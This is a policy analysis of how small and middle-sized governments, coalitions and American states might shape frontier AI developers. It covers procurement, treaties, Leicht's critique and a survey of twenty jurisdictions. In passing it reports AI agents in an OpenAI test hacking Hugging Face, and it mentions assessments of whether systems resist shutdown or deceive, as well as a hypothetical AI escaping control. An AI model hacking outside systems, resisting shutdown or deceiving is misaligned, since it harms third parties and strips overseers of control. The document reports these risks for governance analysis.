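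Purchasing is the sensible place for most governments to start, because they already buy AI and can add a contract clause on incidents or safety frameworks without creating a new agency. California has AI contracts, a March order with open-ended wording, and a frontier law whose terms it could copy into those contracts. If it added frontier safety to its certifications, other states could reuse the text, much as members of the GovAI Coalition reuse San José's forms.

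## The case for coalitions

One small country's market is a tiny share of a developer's sales, but several markets together may be worth enough to change its decisions. In the earlier example, a company could follow a new rule worldwide for $30 million or make a local version for $50 million. It would abandon a single market worth $10 million in profit rather than do either. If four such countries adopted the same rule, leaving them all would cost the company $40 million, so following the rule worldwide would be the cheapest choice.

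Small states can also pool their staff and votes. Ten countries that each pay three specialists could together run a testing institute nearly as large as the EU's 36-person evaluation unit. Small states also hold more than half the votes in the UN General Assembly.

The best precedent is the Nauru Agreement of 1982, under which eight Pacific island countries set common terms for foreign fishing fleets. Seven of the eight have fewer than a million people, but together they control waters that hold much of the world's skipjack tuna. Since 2010 they have required large net-fishing vessels to carry an independent observer and to stay out of certain areas of international waters. They also limit the total number of fishing days and sell them at an agreed minimum price. Their yearly income from access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million by the end of the decade. They were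 able to change the conduct of companies from much larger countries because those companies had few other places to catch as many fish. Frontier developers don't similarly depend on small states, so each of the main proposals for AI coalitions has to rely on some other source of bargaining power.

### Shared capacity among very small states

Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, argues in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* (2026) that no island country of a few hundred thousand people will ever audit a frontier model alone. Shareef describes data protection authorities with one to five technical staff, in countries that may have only two credible suppliers for a national identity system. Shareef proposes setting up regional technical bodies and bargaining jointly through groups such as the Pacific Islands Forum, the Indian Ocean Commission and the Caribbean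 Community (CARICOM).

Shareef proposes that these countries demand common terms from suppliers, written as standards at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Suppliers would have to list their training data sources and subcontractors, and give notice of any change to a model that affects who qualifies for a public service. A person with real authority could overturn any automated decision. Most of these terms concern the use of AI, but the notice requirement would also put some pressure on developers, because a local supplier could report a model change only if the developer had disclosed it.

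Five Eastern Caribbean countries have shared a telephone and internet regulator, ECTEL, since 2000. Its staff do the technical work and make recommendations, while a small commission in each country issues the licences. A similar body for AI could read developers' safety frameworks and test reports for all its members.

Singapore and Rwanda have started with the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which collects advice and examples for governments with few staff. They produced it through the digital branch of the Forum of Small States, a UN group founded in 1992 with 108 members, according to Digital Watch's *Large Models and Small Player Leveraging AI in Small States and Startups* (2025). The playbook contains no commitments and no requests to developers. It is useful mainly because officials who have worked on it know whom to call in other small states.

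### Small groups with complementary strengths

Other writers prefer small groups of countries that each supply a different part of what AI needs. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), a post from Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that no country can build everything itself and that trying to can backfire. Liu gives the example of the supply chain for chips that carry data as light, in which a French company makes the base material, an Israeli company makes the wafers, and an American and a Swedish company make the lasers. Because each needs the others, none can easily impose its terms. Liu wants governments to build such groups deliberately and to accept one another's rules where different methods give equal security and accountability.

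Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) offers a more specific plan, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, testing and computing power, but each would control how its own hospitals, railways and power grids used the results. The governments would also make binding promises to buy from one another's companies, giving those companies enough customers to grow.

These groups would protect their members' access to AI and their choice of supplier. Neither proposal includes a demand for better safety practices from frontier developers, although a group that shared its testing and purchasing could add one fairly easily. Threatening to withhold supplies would be harder. Liu recalls that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own, so a supplier that uses its leverage may lose it. Brookings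 advises middle powers not to treat their supplies as leverage at all.

### A jointly owned frontier laboratory

The most expensive proposal is for the coalition to become a developer itself. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* notes that training a model is a huge one-off expense, the same for a thousand users or a billion, while running it costs more as more people use it. Countries could therefore share the cost of training and then each run the model on their own computers, under their own laws. The post suggests a few main sites, contributions in money or in kind, and licences for all members.

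It cites the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the fusion project ITER as precedents. They show that countries can share the cost of very large projects, but that results can take decades. Airbus began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and research operations are expected to begin in 2034.

Anton Leicht, a sceptic about regulating frontier development from outside, told Reed (2026) in June that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He expected that figure to rise by about $100 billion with every six months of delay. The original estimate averages $125 billion a year, about 0.4% of the combined output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, so they could afford it. But Brookings expected five American companies to spend more than $700 billion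 in 2026 alone, much of it on AI infrastructure.

Leicht guesses that the project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. The OECD.AI post assumes that five European "gigafactories" will have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, or about a sixth of that number in total. Even this looks optimistic, since the European Commission only opened the tender for them on 30 July 2026.

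Leicht thinks the laboratory probably won't happen. He doubts that any treasury would now pay its share of a speculative venture with no clear way to earn the money back. The project would also depend on American chips and, at first, on American AI coding tools. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* recommends against building the laboratory, because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

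If the laboratory did succeed, its members would decide how to test a frontier model and when to release it. None of the other designs offers such direct control. Their decisions would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, however, and a new competitor close behind might give those companies a reason to hurry. The OECD.AI post suggests that the laboratory could compete on reliability instead of trying to lead every benchmark, which would reduce that risk somewhat.

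### A treaty to halt dangerous development

Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI want middle powers to stop the great powers from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Their proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, is a treaty with four main terms:

1. Members ban exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them.
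2. If a country outside the treaty pursues dangerous AI research, members respond with stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
4. The treaty specifies the response to each kind of breach in advance, and all members act together.

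The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. A draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, would instead have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Conjecture and ControlAI suggest using rules like MIRI's to verify compliance, but they assume that neither great power will cooperate at first.

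The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30% of the world's output but about 9% of its people. To meet it, they would need India, or several countries as populous as Indonesia and Brazil. Small states would barely affect either total, though they could help with drafting and persuasion.

Members would give up American and Chinese AI services, and the self-defence clause could lead to a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that the measures depart significantly from established custom, but argue that the risk of human extinction justifies them. They also concede that even total isolation may fail once a great power believes superintelligence is within reach. The proposal therefore depends on governments joining before the danger is obvious, when they have the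 least reason to accept these losses and risks.

### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have so far agreed to much less. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI on 17 May 2024. Its 46 member states negotiated the text along with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

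Ten parties signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Six of them have fewer than six million people: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino. The other four were the EU, Israel, Britain and the United States. According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026.

Signing the treaty does not oblige a country to follow it. The treaty comes into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that only the EU had ratified it by October 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. If the last of these arrived just before Christmas, the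 convention would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027.

The convention would have little effect on frontier developers in any case. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must apply it to its own public authorities but can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what developers already have to do in Europe.

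### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Small states such as Costa Rica, which has about five million people, have been more prominent at the UN. In September 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it. That November the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead the negotiations, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025).

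The two ambassadors who led the negotiations also wrote the text. They published an outline in February 2025, a first draft in March and three revisions by late June, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In their covering letter to the second revision, published by the United Nations (2025), they said they had combined members' edits with their own "bridging proposals" where delegations disagreed. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated a fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless someone objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. On 26 August all 193 members adopted the resolution by consensus, after what Rahimi-Midani's *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) calls months of difficult negotiations.

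The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The experts include nominees from Latvia, Singapore and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people.

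El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that delegations came from 163 countries. AI diplomacy usually attracts much narrower participation. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that only a few states continuously take part in the most important international initiatives on AI.

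A majority at the UN might not support stricter rules for frontier models, however. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The panel's chairs also chose not to recommend policies, for fear of politicising its evidence. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

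Costa Rica shaped the panel and the dialogue, within limits that the members had set in 2024. Its influence on frontier developers is still at the first level. The panel informs governments and the dialogue lets them talk, but neither can require a company to run a test.

### Joint action by American states

American states need Congress's consent for agreements that would increase their power at its expense, so they usually cooperate through similar laws and joint enforcement. Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have coordinated on how to define an AI incident. This should make reports from the two states easier to compare and give developers less reason to argue that an event counts in one state but not the other.

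State attorneys general have gone further in making joint demands. In December 2025, more than 40 of them, from states and territories, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots that encourage delusions. They asked for safeguards, including independent audits. The letter had no legal force, but each attorney general can sue a company under state consumer law.

Tobacco companies changed their conduct under that kind of pressure. In 1998 the four largest agreed with 46 states to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising and to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Most of those states had already sued them, and four others had settled earlier. The attorneys general could also point to decades of illness and its cost to public health programmes. Frontier models have no comparable record of damage, so a joint case about catastrophic risk would be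 much harder to win. For now, the three states with frontier laws could agree on shared guidance and investigate suspected violations together.

### When one member gets a better offer

Suppose ten countries each bring a developer $200 million in yearly profit. They demand that an outside body test every new model before its release anywhere in the world, and threaten to ban the developer from their markets if it refuses. The tests and the resulting delays would cost the developer $1.7 billion a year.

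| Countries in the coalition | Yearly profit at risk | Yearly cost of the tests | Cheaper choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.0 billion | $1.7 billion | Accept the tests |
| 9 | $1.8 billion | $1.7 billion | Accept the tests |
| 8 | $1.6 billion | $1.7 billion | Leave the markets |

The threat still works if one country leaves, but fails if a second does. Suppose also that the tests reduce risk by an amount worth $100 million a year to each country. The developer offers one country a data centre worth $20 million a year if it leaves. The other nine can still force the developer to accept the tests, so any of the ten would gain by leaving first, because it would get the data centre and still benefit from safer models.

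The developer has to offer the second country more, because its departure would end the tests, but $150 million would be enough. The developer would then spend $170 million a year to avoid a cost of $1.7 billion, and the eight remaining countries would have to choose between a ban that achieves nothing and a public retreat.

**Side payments.** The eight could pay the second country to stay. Leaving would make it $50 million a year better off, so $7 million from each of the eight would be enough, and they would still gain far more from the tests than they paid. But the developer can raise its offer. The eight would pay at most $800 million between them, so they could not match an offer above $900 million, and such an offer would still save the developer money. Paying one country also encourages the rest to threaten to leave.

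Benefits that only members receive may work better than cash. Suppose the countries adopted the reciprocal purchasing that Brookings recommends, and each gained $150 million a year from it while it stayed in the coalition. The first country would refuse the $20 million data centre, and the second would refuse anything below $250 million.

**Automatic triggers.** A ban would also hurt businesses that rely on the model in the ten countries, so the developer may doubt that their governments would impose it. To make the threat more credible, each country could pass a law in advance that suspends sales on a fixed date unless the outside body confirms the tests. To back down, a government would then have to repeal the law in public. Conjecture and ControlAI's treaty uses the same idea, and its entry threshold protects early members from bearing the burden while the group is still too small. In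 the example, the laws should take effect only when all ten countries have passed them, because a group of nine would become too small if one country left.

A trigger makes the threat more believable but not larger. If only eight countries remained, the ban would begin on time and the developer would leave. Real coalitions are also less equal than this one. If the EU supplied half of the $2 billion, the small members could not sustain the threat without it.

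A great power could offer a wavering member far more than a developer could, including trade and military support. Some likely members already have ties that a great power could exploit. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in June 2026. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and a rival organisation led by China. According to Brookings, a draft American letter reported in August would tell countries they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it.

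### Slow treaties and sudden crises

Coalitions take a long time to form. More than 21 months passed between the UN's decision to create a dialogue and its first session, a two-day meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, that length would have grown about eightfold to fortyfold over the 21 months.

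Supporters reply that governments can act much faster in a crisis, particularly if someone has already drafted a text. MIRI's *The Coalition* lists rivals that cooperated under a serious threat, such as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Those cases show that enemies can cooperate, but the rivals faced an army that everyone could see.

The Chernobyl accident is a closer parallel. It produced quick agreement only on the subjects for which a text was ready. In 1984 and 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on how countries should report nuclear accidents and help one another. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, negotiators turned the guidelines into two treaties, which governments adopted that September. The treaty on early warnings came into force a month later. Governments did not adopt a binding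 convention on reactor safety until 1994.

AI had a smaller shock in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 21 September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for action but wanted countries to license developers and exclude those that could not meet basic safety requirements. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, objects to relying on crises at all. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning, which could be far worse.

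Small states can afford to draft a treaty well, and they need not wait to use it. They could start with a treaty on reporting AI incidents, because New York and Illinois already have a definition and a 72-hour deadline that drafters could borrow. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day after the 22 countries adopted their declaration, so the United States would probably stay out. Members could still bar a company from selling a frontier model in their markets unless it sent them its incident reports. Even a small group might succeed, because sending copies of the reports would cost companies so little.

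## The case against trying to influence development from outside

In January 2026 Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that governments without frontier developers should stop trying to change what American companies do, because such attempts rarely work and do harm of their own. Even a modest treaty on incident reports would be such an attempt. Leicht takes the risks of advanced AI seriously and wrote for people who campaign to reduce them, so he disagrees with them about where their effort does the most good.

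### Why Leicht expects outside pressure to fail

Leicht's criticism extends beyond treaties. He also counts a law that only sets conditions for selling a model in Europe as an attempt to control development if a company can neither afford to lose the European market nor build a separate model for it.

He accepts that such laws once worked, and suggests the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, as the likely example. In his account, mid-level officials settle the details of a market rule while senior politicians and the public take little notice. Companies then build their procedures around the rule, which makes it hard to remove once opposition grows. Each new rule of this kind meets opposition sooner than the last.

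The GDPR is a doubtful example of a law that few people noticed. Members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments to it, and American companies lobbied against it for years. Publicity can also help a rule spread. Other US states copied California's breach-notice law only after the ChoicePoint case made the news. But those states were regulating companies in their own markets, and no foreign government defended them. Leicht's argument is stronger for rules that a more powerful government wants to stop.

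Leicht thinks AI is now too prominent for the old method of influencing development from outside. Governments treat AI as central to their economies and security, so they hesitate to leave it to officials in Brussels or Geneva. The US administration also watches closely who regulates American technology companies, and Leicht expects that even a Democratic president would not welcome more European rules. He writes much less about whether outsiders could influence developers in China.

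The next step in the argument is that the United States will refuse any limit that matters. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice an effective tool, but predicts that a developer will enlist the US administration as soon as a requirement becomes costly. He is equally sceptical of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. He argues that the UN has no power over an issue when a major power objects.

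Events since January give his prediction some support. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and President Trump rejected international governance of AI the day after 22 countries called for human control. But the Commission's powers over model providers began on schedule in August, and it has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Answering questions takes little effort, so an order to withdraw a model or change how a company trains it would be a better test.

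### The harm Leicht sees in trying

Leicht writes that opponents of AI safety measures in the United States now dismiss them as "European-style". Campaigners have also said openly that they want to use foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies. He thinks this has made Washington reject even agreements it might once have tolerated.

Campaigners also do damage at home when they ask Ottawa or Berlin for frontier regulation, because the government would have to use its limited influence with Washington to seek a benefit that the whole world would share. Some have also been reluctant to support European data centres or models, for fear of adding another competitor to the race. Leicht thinks ministers then stop listening to them on subjects where their expertise would be useful, such as protecting the country from AI-assisted crime. The safety movement also has too few skilled people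 and too little money to work well on both frontier regulation and these domestic subjects.

Leicht doesn't measure any of these effects. The American reaction is plausible at the federal level, but it did not stop New York and Illinois from passing frontier laws after the EU published its code. The argument about national standing is harder to dismiss, because a minister can reasonably ask what the country gains by quarreling with its main ally.

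### What he would have governments do instead

Leicht wants these governments to focus on how people use AI at home and on making their countries harder to hurt. Criminals and terrorists may attack rich countries whose defences are out of date. A government that cannot control the models has to invest in protection, and Leicht wants defensive technology to develop faster than the dangerous abilities it guards against. He thinks Europe's growing military budgets could pay for this.

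Leicht's second concern is economic. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the government there can tax the developers and redistribute the money. A country without developers could lose both jobs and tax revenue to companies abroad. Leicht therefore argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (July 2026) that people in such countries should worry more than anyone else. Leicht and Ball are more hopeful in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), where they argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

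Leicht also argues that this work would make the world safer. Countries that fall behind may start wars while they still have a chance of winning, or cut off chip-making supplies in desperation. A country that becomes stronger might one day influence development after all, for example through a jointly owned laboratory.

A small state that pursues its national interest can still become dependent on a larger one. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy resources to obtain advanced American models and data centres. It warns that the junior partner in such a deal has few options if the larger country changes its priorities.

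Forethought disputes that countries must choose between serving their national interest and influencing development. It proposes that middle powers use their economic and military leverage to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China overpower them. Developers would have to train their models differently, but the countries applying the pressure would benefit directly. This answers Leicht's point about national standing but doesn't address American resistance, since Washington would probably resent this demand more than a request for safety tests.

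### Waiting for a crisis, and preparing for one

Another group of sceptics agrees that outsiders can achieve little now but thinks a disaster could change that. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that better summits will not solve the problem because the main players want different things. The United States wants to protect its industry from regulation, and China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights. Most other countries want access to AI more than they want strict rules. Public bodies also lack resources. Britain gave its testing institute £100 million over two years, which the paper describes as less than major developers spend in a week.

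A crisis that crosses borders could weaken this resistance by making inaction more costly than cooperation. It might begin with AI failures that freeze financial markets, or with a system that escapes human control. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three earlier crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hurt all the major economies, and governments could build on existing institutions. It led to a new Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks.
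- **The WannaCry attack of 2017** locked computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. It was limited enough for technical experts to coordinate informally, and governments then strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies.
- **The COVID-19 pandemic** killed millions of people but produced little lasting international machinery. Governments argued over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and gave the World Health Organization no power to enforce its advice.

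They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if nobody can deny the problem, it harms all major powers about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for cooperation already exist. Three cases chosen for their differences can suggest such conditions but cannot show how often they hold. An AI disaster could easily resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis. If an American model caused a blackout in Europe, for example, the harm would be unequal, and governments would probably dispute whether the model or its user was to blame.

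Wilkinson and colleagues also differ most from Leicht on this point. Leicht expects public attention to make Washington more protective of its control over AI, while they expect a sufficiently shocking event to change what Washington wants.

They advise governments to prepare now by drafting treaties in separate parts that can be matched to whatever happens, agreeing in advance on unacceptable risks, setting up emergency contacts, and giving testing institutes a formal role in a crisis. They point to a draft agreement on HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, that was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A small state could do much of this work without asking a developer for anything, so Leicht's concern about conflict with Washington hardly applies to such work.

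### What twenty governments have put in writing

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on what governments outside the two leading countries have actually done. In June and July 2026 five researchers searched official sources in nineteen middle-power jurisdictions and the EU. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. They then divided each document into provisions, usually one for each section, and sorted them into four areas:

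1. assessment of large-scale risks;
2. evaluation of models and checks on developers' claims;
3. prohibitions, and monitoring for breaches;
4. reports of serious incidents.

For each provision, the researchers recorded who has to act, how firm the wording is and whether the document is legally binding. For example, the EU's rule that providers of the riskiest models must test them is a binding duty on a developer, while Singapore's testing guide for language-model applications is voluntary advice. They also recorded when a full search found nothing in one of the areas. An AI model proposed the coding for about 80% of the records, but a researcher checked each of them against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

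The search produced 382 provisions from 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three areas, according to the paper's abstract (fifteen in its conclusion). Only 85 provisions (22%) are binding. The EU and Brazil have more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

The gap is clearest in evaluation, where six of 136 provisions are binding. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the paper also lists an article of South Korea's AI law as binding and as applying to the company that built the model. The Korean article only requires companies to make an effort to have certain systems certified, which may explain the discrepancy. South Korea does have binding duties on risk assessment, so it is the clearest case outside the EU of a government attempting what Leicht advises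 against. It has also promised not to fine companies for at least the first year, so there will be no evidence about enforcement before 2027.

The smaller countries in the sample took very different routes:

- **Singapore** has 27 provisions in thirteen documents. They cover all four areas, but risk assessment only once. The government has promised to test frontier models itself. It recommends that companies report incidents above some level of seriousness, but has not set the level.
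- **Switzerland** has one relevant document, which contains a prohibition and is not binding. An expert reviewer attributed this to Swiss reliance on the EU's AI Act, which also applies to companies outside the EU.
- **Israel** has only eight provisions, none of them binding, but one connects to a system that already works. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and others to file a report if they suspect that someone is using generative AI or deepfakes for fraud.
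- **The United Arab Emirates** has 32 provisions and no duty to report incidents. Its only binding rules come from the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, which in 2026 added a certification scheme to check compliance with two conditional bans from 2023.

New South Wales, an Australian state, asks its agencies some of the most direct questions about loss of control. They must assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. These questions apply to systems the state itself uses, so a developer has to answer them only if it wants the state as a customer.

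### Which parts of Leicht's case the data support

The data support Leicht's description of what these governments can readily regulate. Most of the provisions deal with how companies, public agencies and online platforms use AI, and few bind developers. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI and 24 concern what a system can do. Outside the EU, no law in force requires developers to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends".

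That conclusion goes too far, because a country can publish plenty of guidance on chatbots and still be badly prepared for an AI-assisted cyberattack. Leicht wants governments to invest in defences, change their economic strategies and prepare for job losses, and none of the four areas covers these. The researchers also excluded documents on defence and national security, where much of the work on resilience would appear.

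The data also cannot show that binding rules on developers would fail. A government may have no such rule because it expected American pressure, copied a neighbour's guidance or never considered one. Chile's bill, which would bind developers, has been before the legislature since 2024. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that it was unlikely to go further in its present form. They pointed to opposition from universities, companies and civil society, and to a new government that had not supported it, neither of which involves Washington.

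The dataset also records what documents require, not what companies do. A Japanese interviewee explained that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although the sample contains no binding rules from Japan. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it. Some voluntary rules therefore work, at least on companies that must deal with the regulator regularly. It is less certain that a frontier developer in San Francisco would respond the same way.

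Schwab and colleagues list other limits of their study. They chose the twenty jurisdictions for variety and for the languages their team could read, so the percentages do not represent jurisdictions worldwide. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete. Their data end on 30 July 2026, so they do not cover enforcement of the act since August.

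### Replies from outside the great powers

Governments can act without a treaty. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Other legislatures could give their evaluators that power, or name someone to monitor an existing prohibition. Schwab and colleagues also suggest that a country that keeps records of serious incidents could share them with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers. Sharing records would cost little and provoke few objections. Giving a Canadian or Singaporean institute power over American models would be much closer to what Leicht warns against.

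**Very small places can experiment quickly.** The Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people, has no AI regulator and does not plan to create one. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI part of its digital strategy, writes in *When the framework doesn't fit* that the territory is looking to add AI to the work of its financial regulator and ombudsman instead. Deasey-Weinstein can bring all the relevant decision-makers into one room and test an approach within months. The EU, by contrast, allocated about €1 billion to implementing its AI Act and still fell behind.

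This reply is compatible with Leicht's advice, since the Cayman plans concern how people use AI. If a trial worked, larger governments could copy it, as Scotland copied Ireland's smoking ban. Deasey-Weinstein doesn't yet report results. A trial on this scale could test whether an incident form is clear or whether a bank understands a new duty, but not how a frontier developer would respond to a demand from a market that matters to it.

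**Many countries have little influence to redirect.** Deasey-Weinstein notes that the UN counted 118 countries that took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. In an online discussion, Oladimeji objected that Leicht's argument is really about places like Canada, Britain and the EU, which have working institutions and enough economic weight for developers to notice their interests. Nigeria has about 220 million people and a strong financial technology industry, but is almost absent from the meetings where governments discuss AI rules. Advising it to stop using its influence on frontier regulation makes little sense if it has hardly any. Teaching its officials how AI systems fail would probably be more useful, because this knowledge would help them protect Nigerians and negotiate abroad.

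Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills that would put binding duties on developers, while several richer countries in the sample prefer voluntary methods. None of the four bills has passed. If one does, it will show whether companies comply, withdraw or ignore the law in a market they could give up more easily than Europe.

### Why the argument stops at the American border

Leicht's case concerns foreign governments. He even measures the EU's code against California's SB 53, and doubts that the code achieved enough beyond it to justify the effort. On paper, the EU's fines and its powers to inspect models go far beyond California's, but Leicht doubts that the EU could ever use those powers over American objections.

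California can't be accused of regulating the American economy from abroad, because its legislators answer to American voters and the companies operate in the state. New York and Illinois share most of that advantage, although fewer developers work there. President Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, but a state can challenge him in an American court with constitutional arguments that Singapore or Canada could not use to protect their own laws from American retaliation.

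## Whether local rules change how developers behave

California has more legal room than Singapore or Canada to regulate frontier developers, but that matters only if its law changes what they do. A developer facing a local rule can follow it everywhere, follow it only where it applies, or leave the market. Its choice depends as much on what the rule requires as on the size of the market.

### Comply, split or leave

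Suppose a developer makes $3.6 billion in profit a year worldwide, including $800 million from a large state and $20 million from a small country. For each new duty, it picks the cheapest of the three options, where the cost of leaving is the profit it would lose there. The yearly costs below are invented and assume that delaying a new model by a month loses a quarter of that month's profit, because most customers keep paying for the old one.

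| Duty | Cost worldwide | Cost in that market only | Choice in the large state | Choice in the small country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | $3 million | $3 million | Publish it once for everyone | Publish it once for everyone |
| Block one kind of image | $40 million | $5 million | Block it there only | Block it there only |
| Complete a month of outside tests before release | $75 million | $17 million in the state, $0.4 million in the country | Release a month later there | Release a month later there |
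| Train the model without certain data | $150 million | $400 million | Change the model for everyone | Leave |

The large state does better than the small country only in the last row, where making a separate version costs more than changing the model for everyone. The testing row is discouraging for both governments because a developer can hold back a release in one place, and it loses less by doing so the smaller the place is. The tests might still reveal a flaw that affects everyone, but customers elsewhere would already have been using the model for a month.

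Leaving is harder in practice than in the table. A developer with its offices in San Francisco could not escape California's law just by turning away Californian customers. Leaving the European market may not be enough either. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly.

A developer can also break the rule and risk a fine. If it saw a one-in-five chance of paying California's maximum of $1 million, the expected cost would be $200,000, far less than the $3 million cost of the framework. The European Commission is a bigger threat because it can also restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so for a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same one-in-five chance would have an expected cost of $120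 million. Developers have published frameworks under California's law anyway, so the fine is probably not their main reason. They also have to consider lawsuits, customers, their own staff and what legislators might do next.

### Paperwork or the model itself

Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of how far the EU's AI rules will spread. Christoph argued in April 2026 that companies can split their compliance with AI rules more easily than they could with the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. With AI, a company can use the same trained model in every country but vary the risk assessments and disclosures, giving European customers the full documents and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may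 eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to affect development.

Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice all apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code will follow it everywhere.

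Iradukunda is probably right about training and security. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data would need a second training run to sell an unfiltered model elsewhere. It also can't protect a model's weights from theft for European customers alone, since thieves need only one copy. But the code's examples of safeguards also include filters on what users type and what the model answers, and a developer can switch those on by country. Most duties in the three state laws concern documents and reports, so Christoph's description fits them better.

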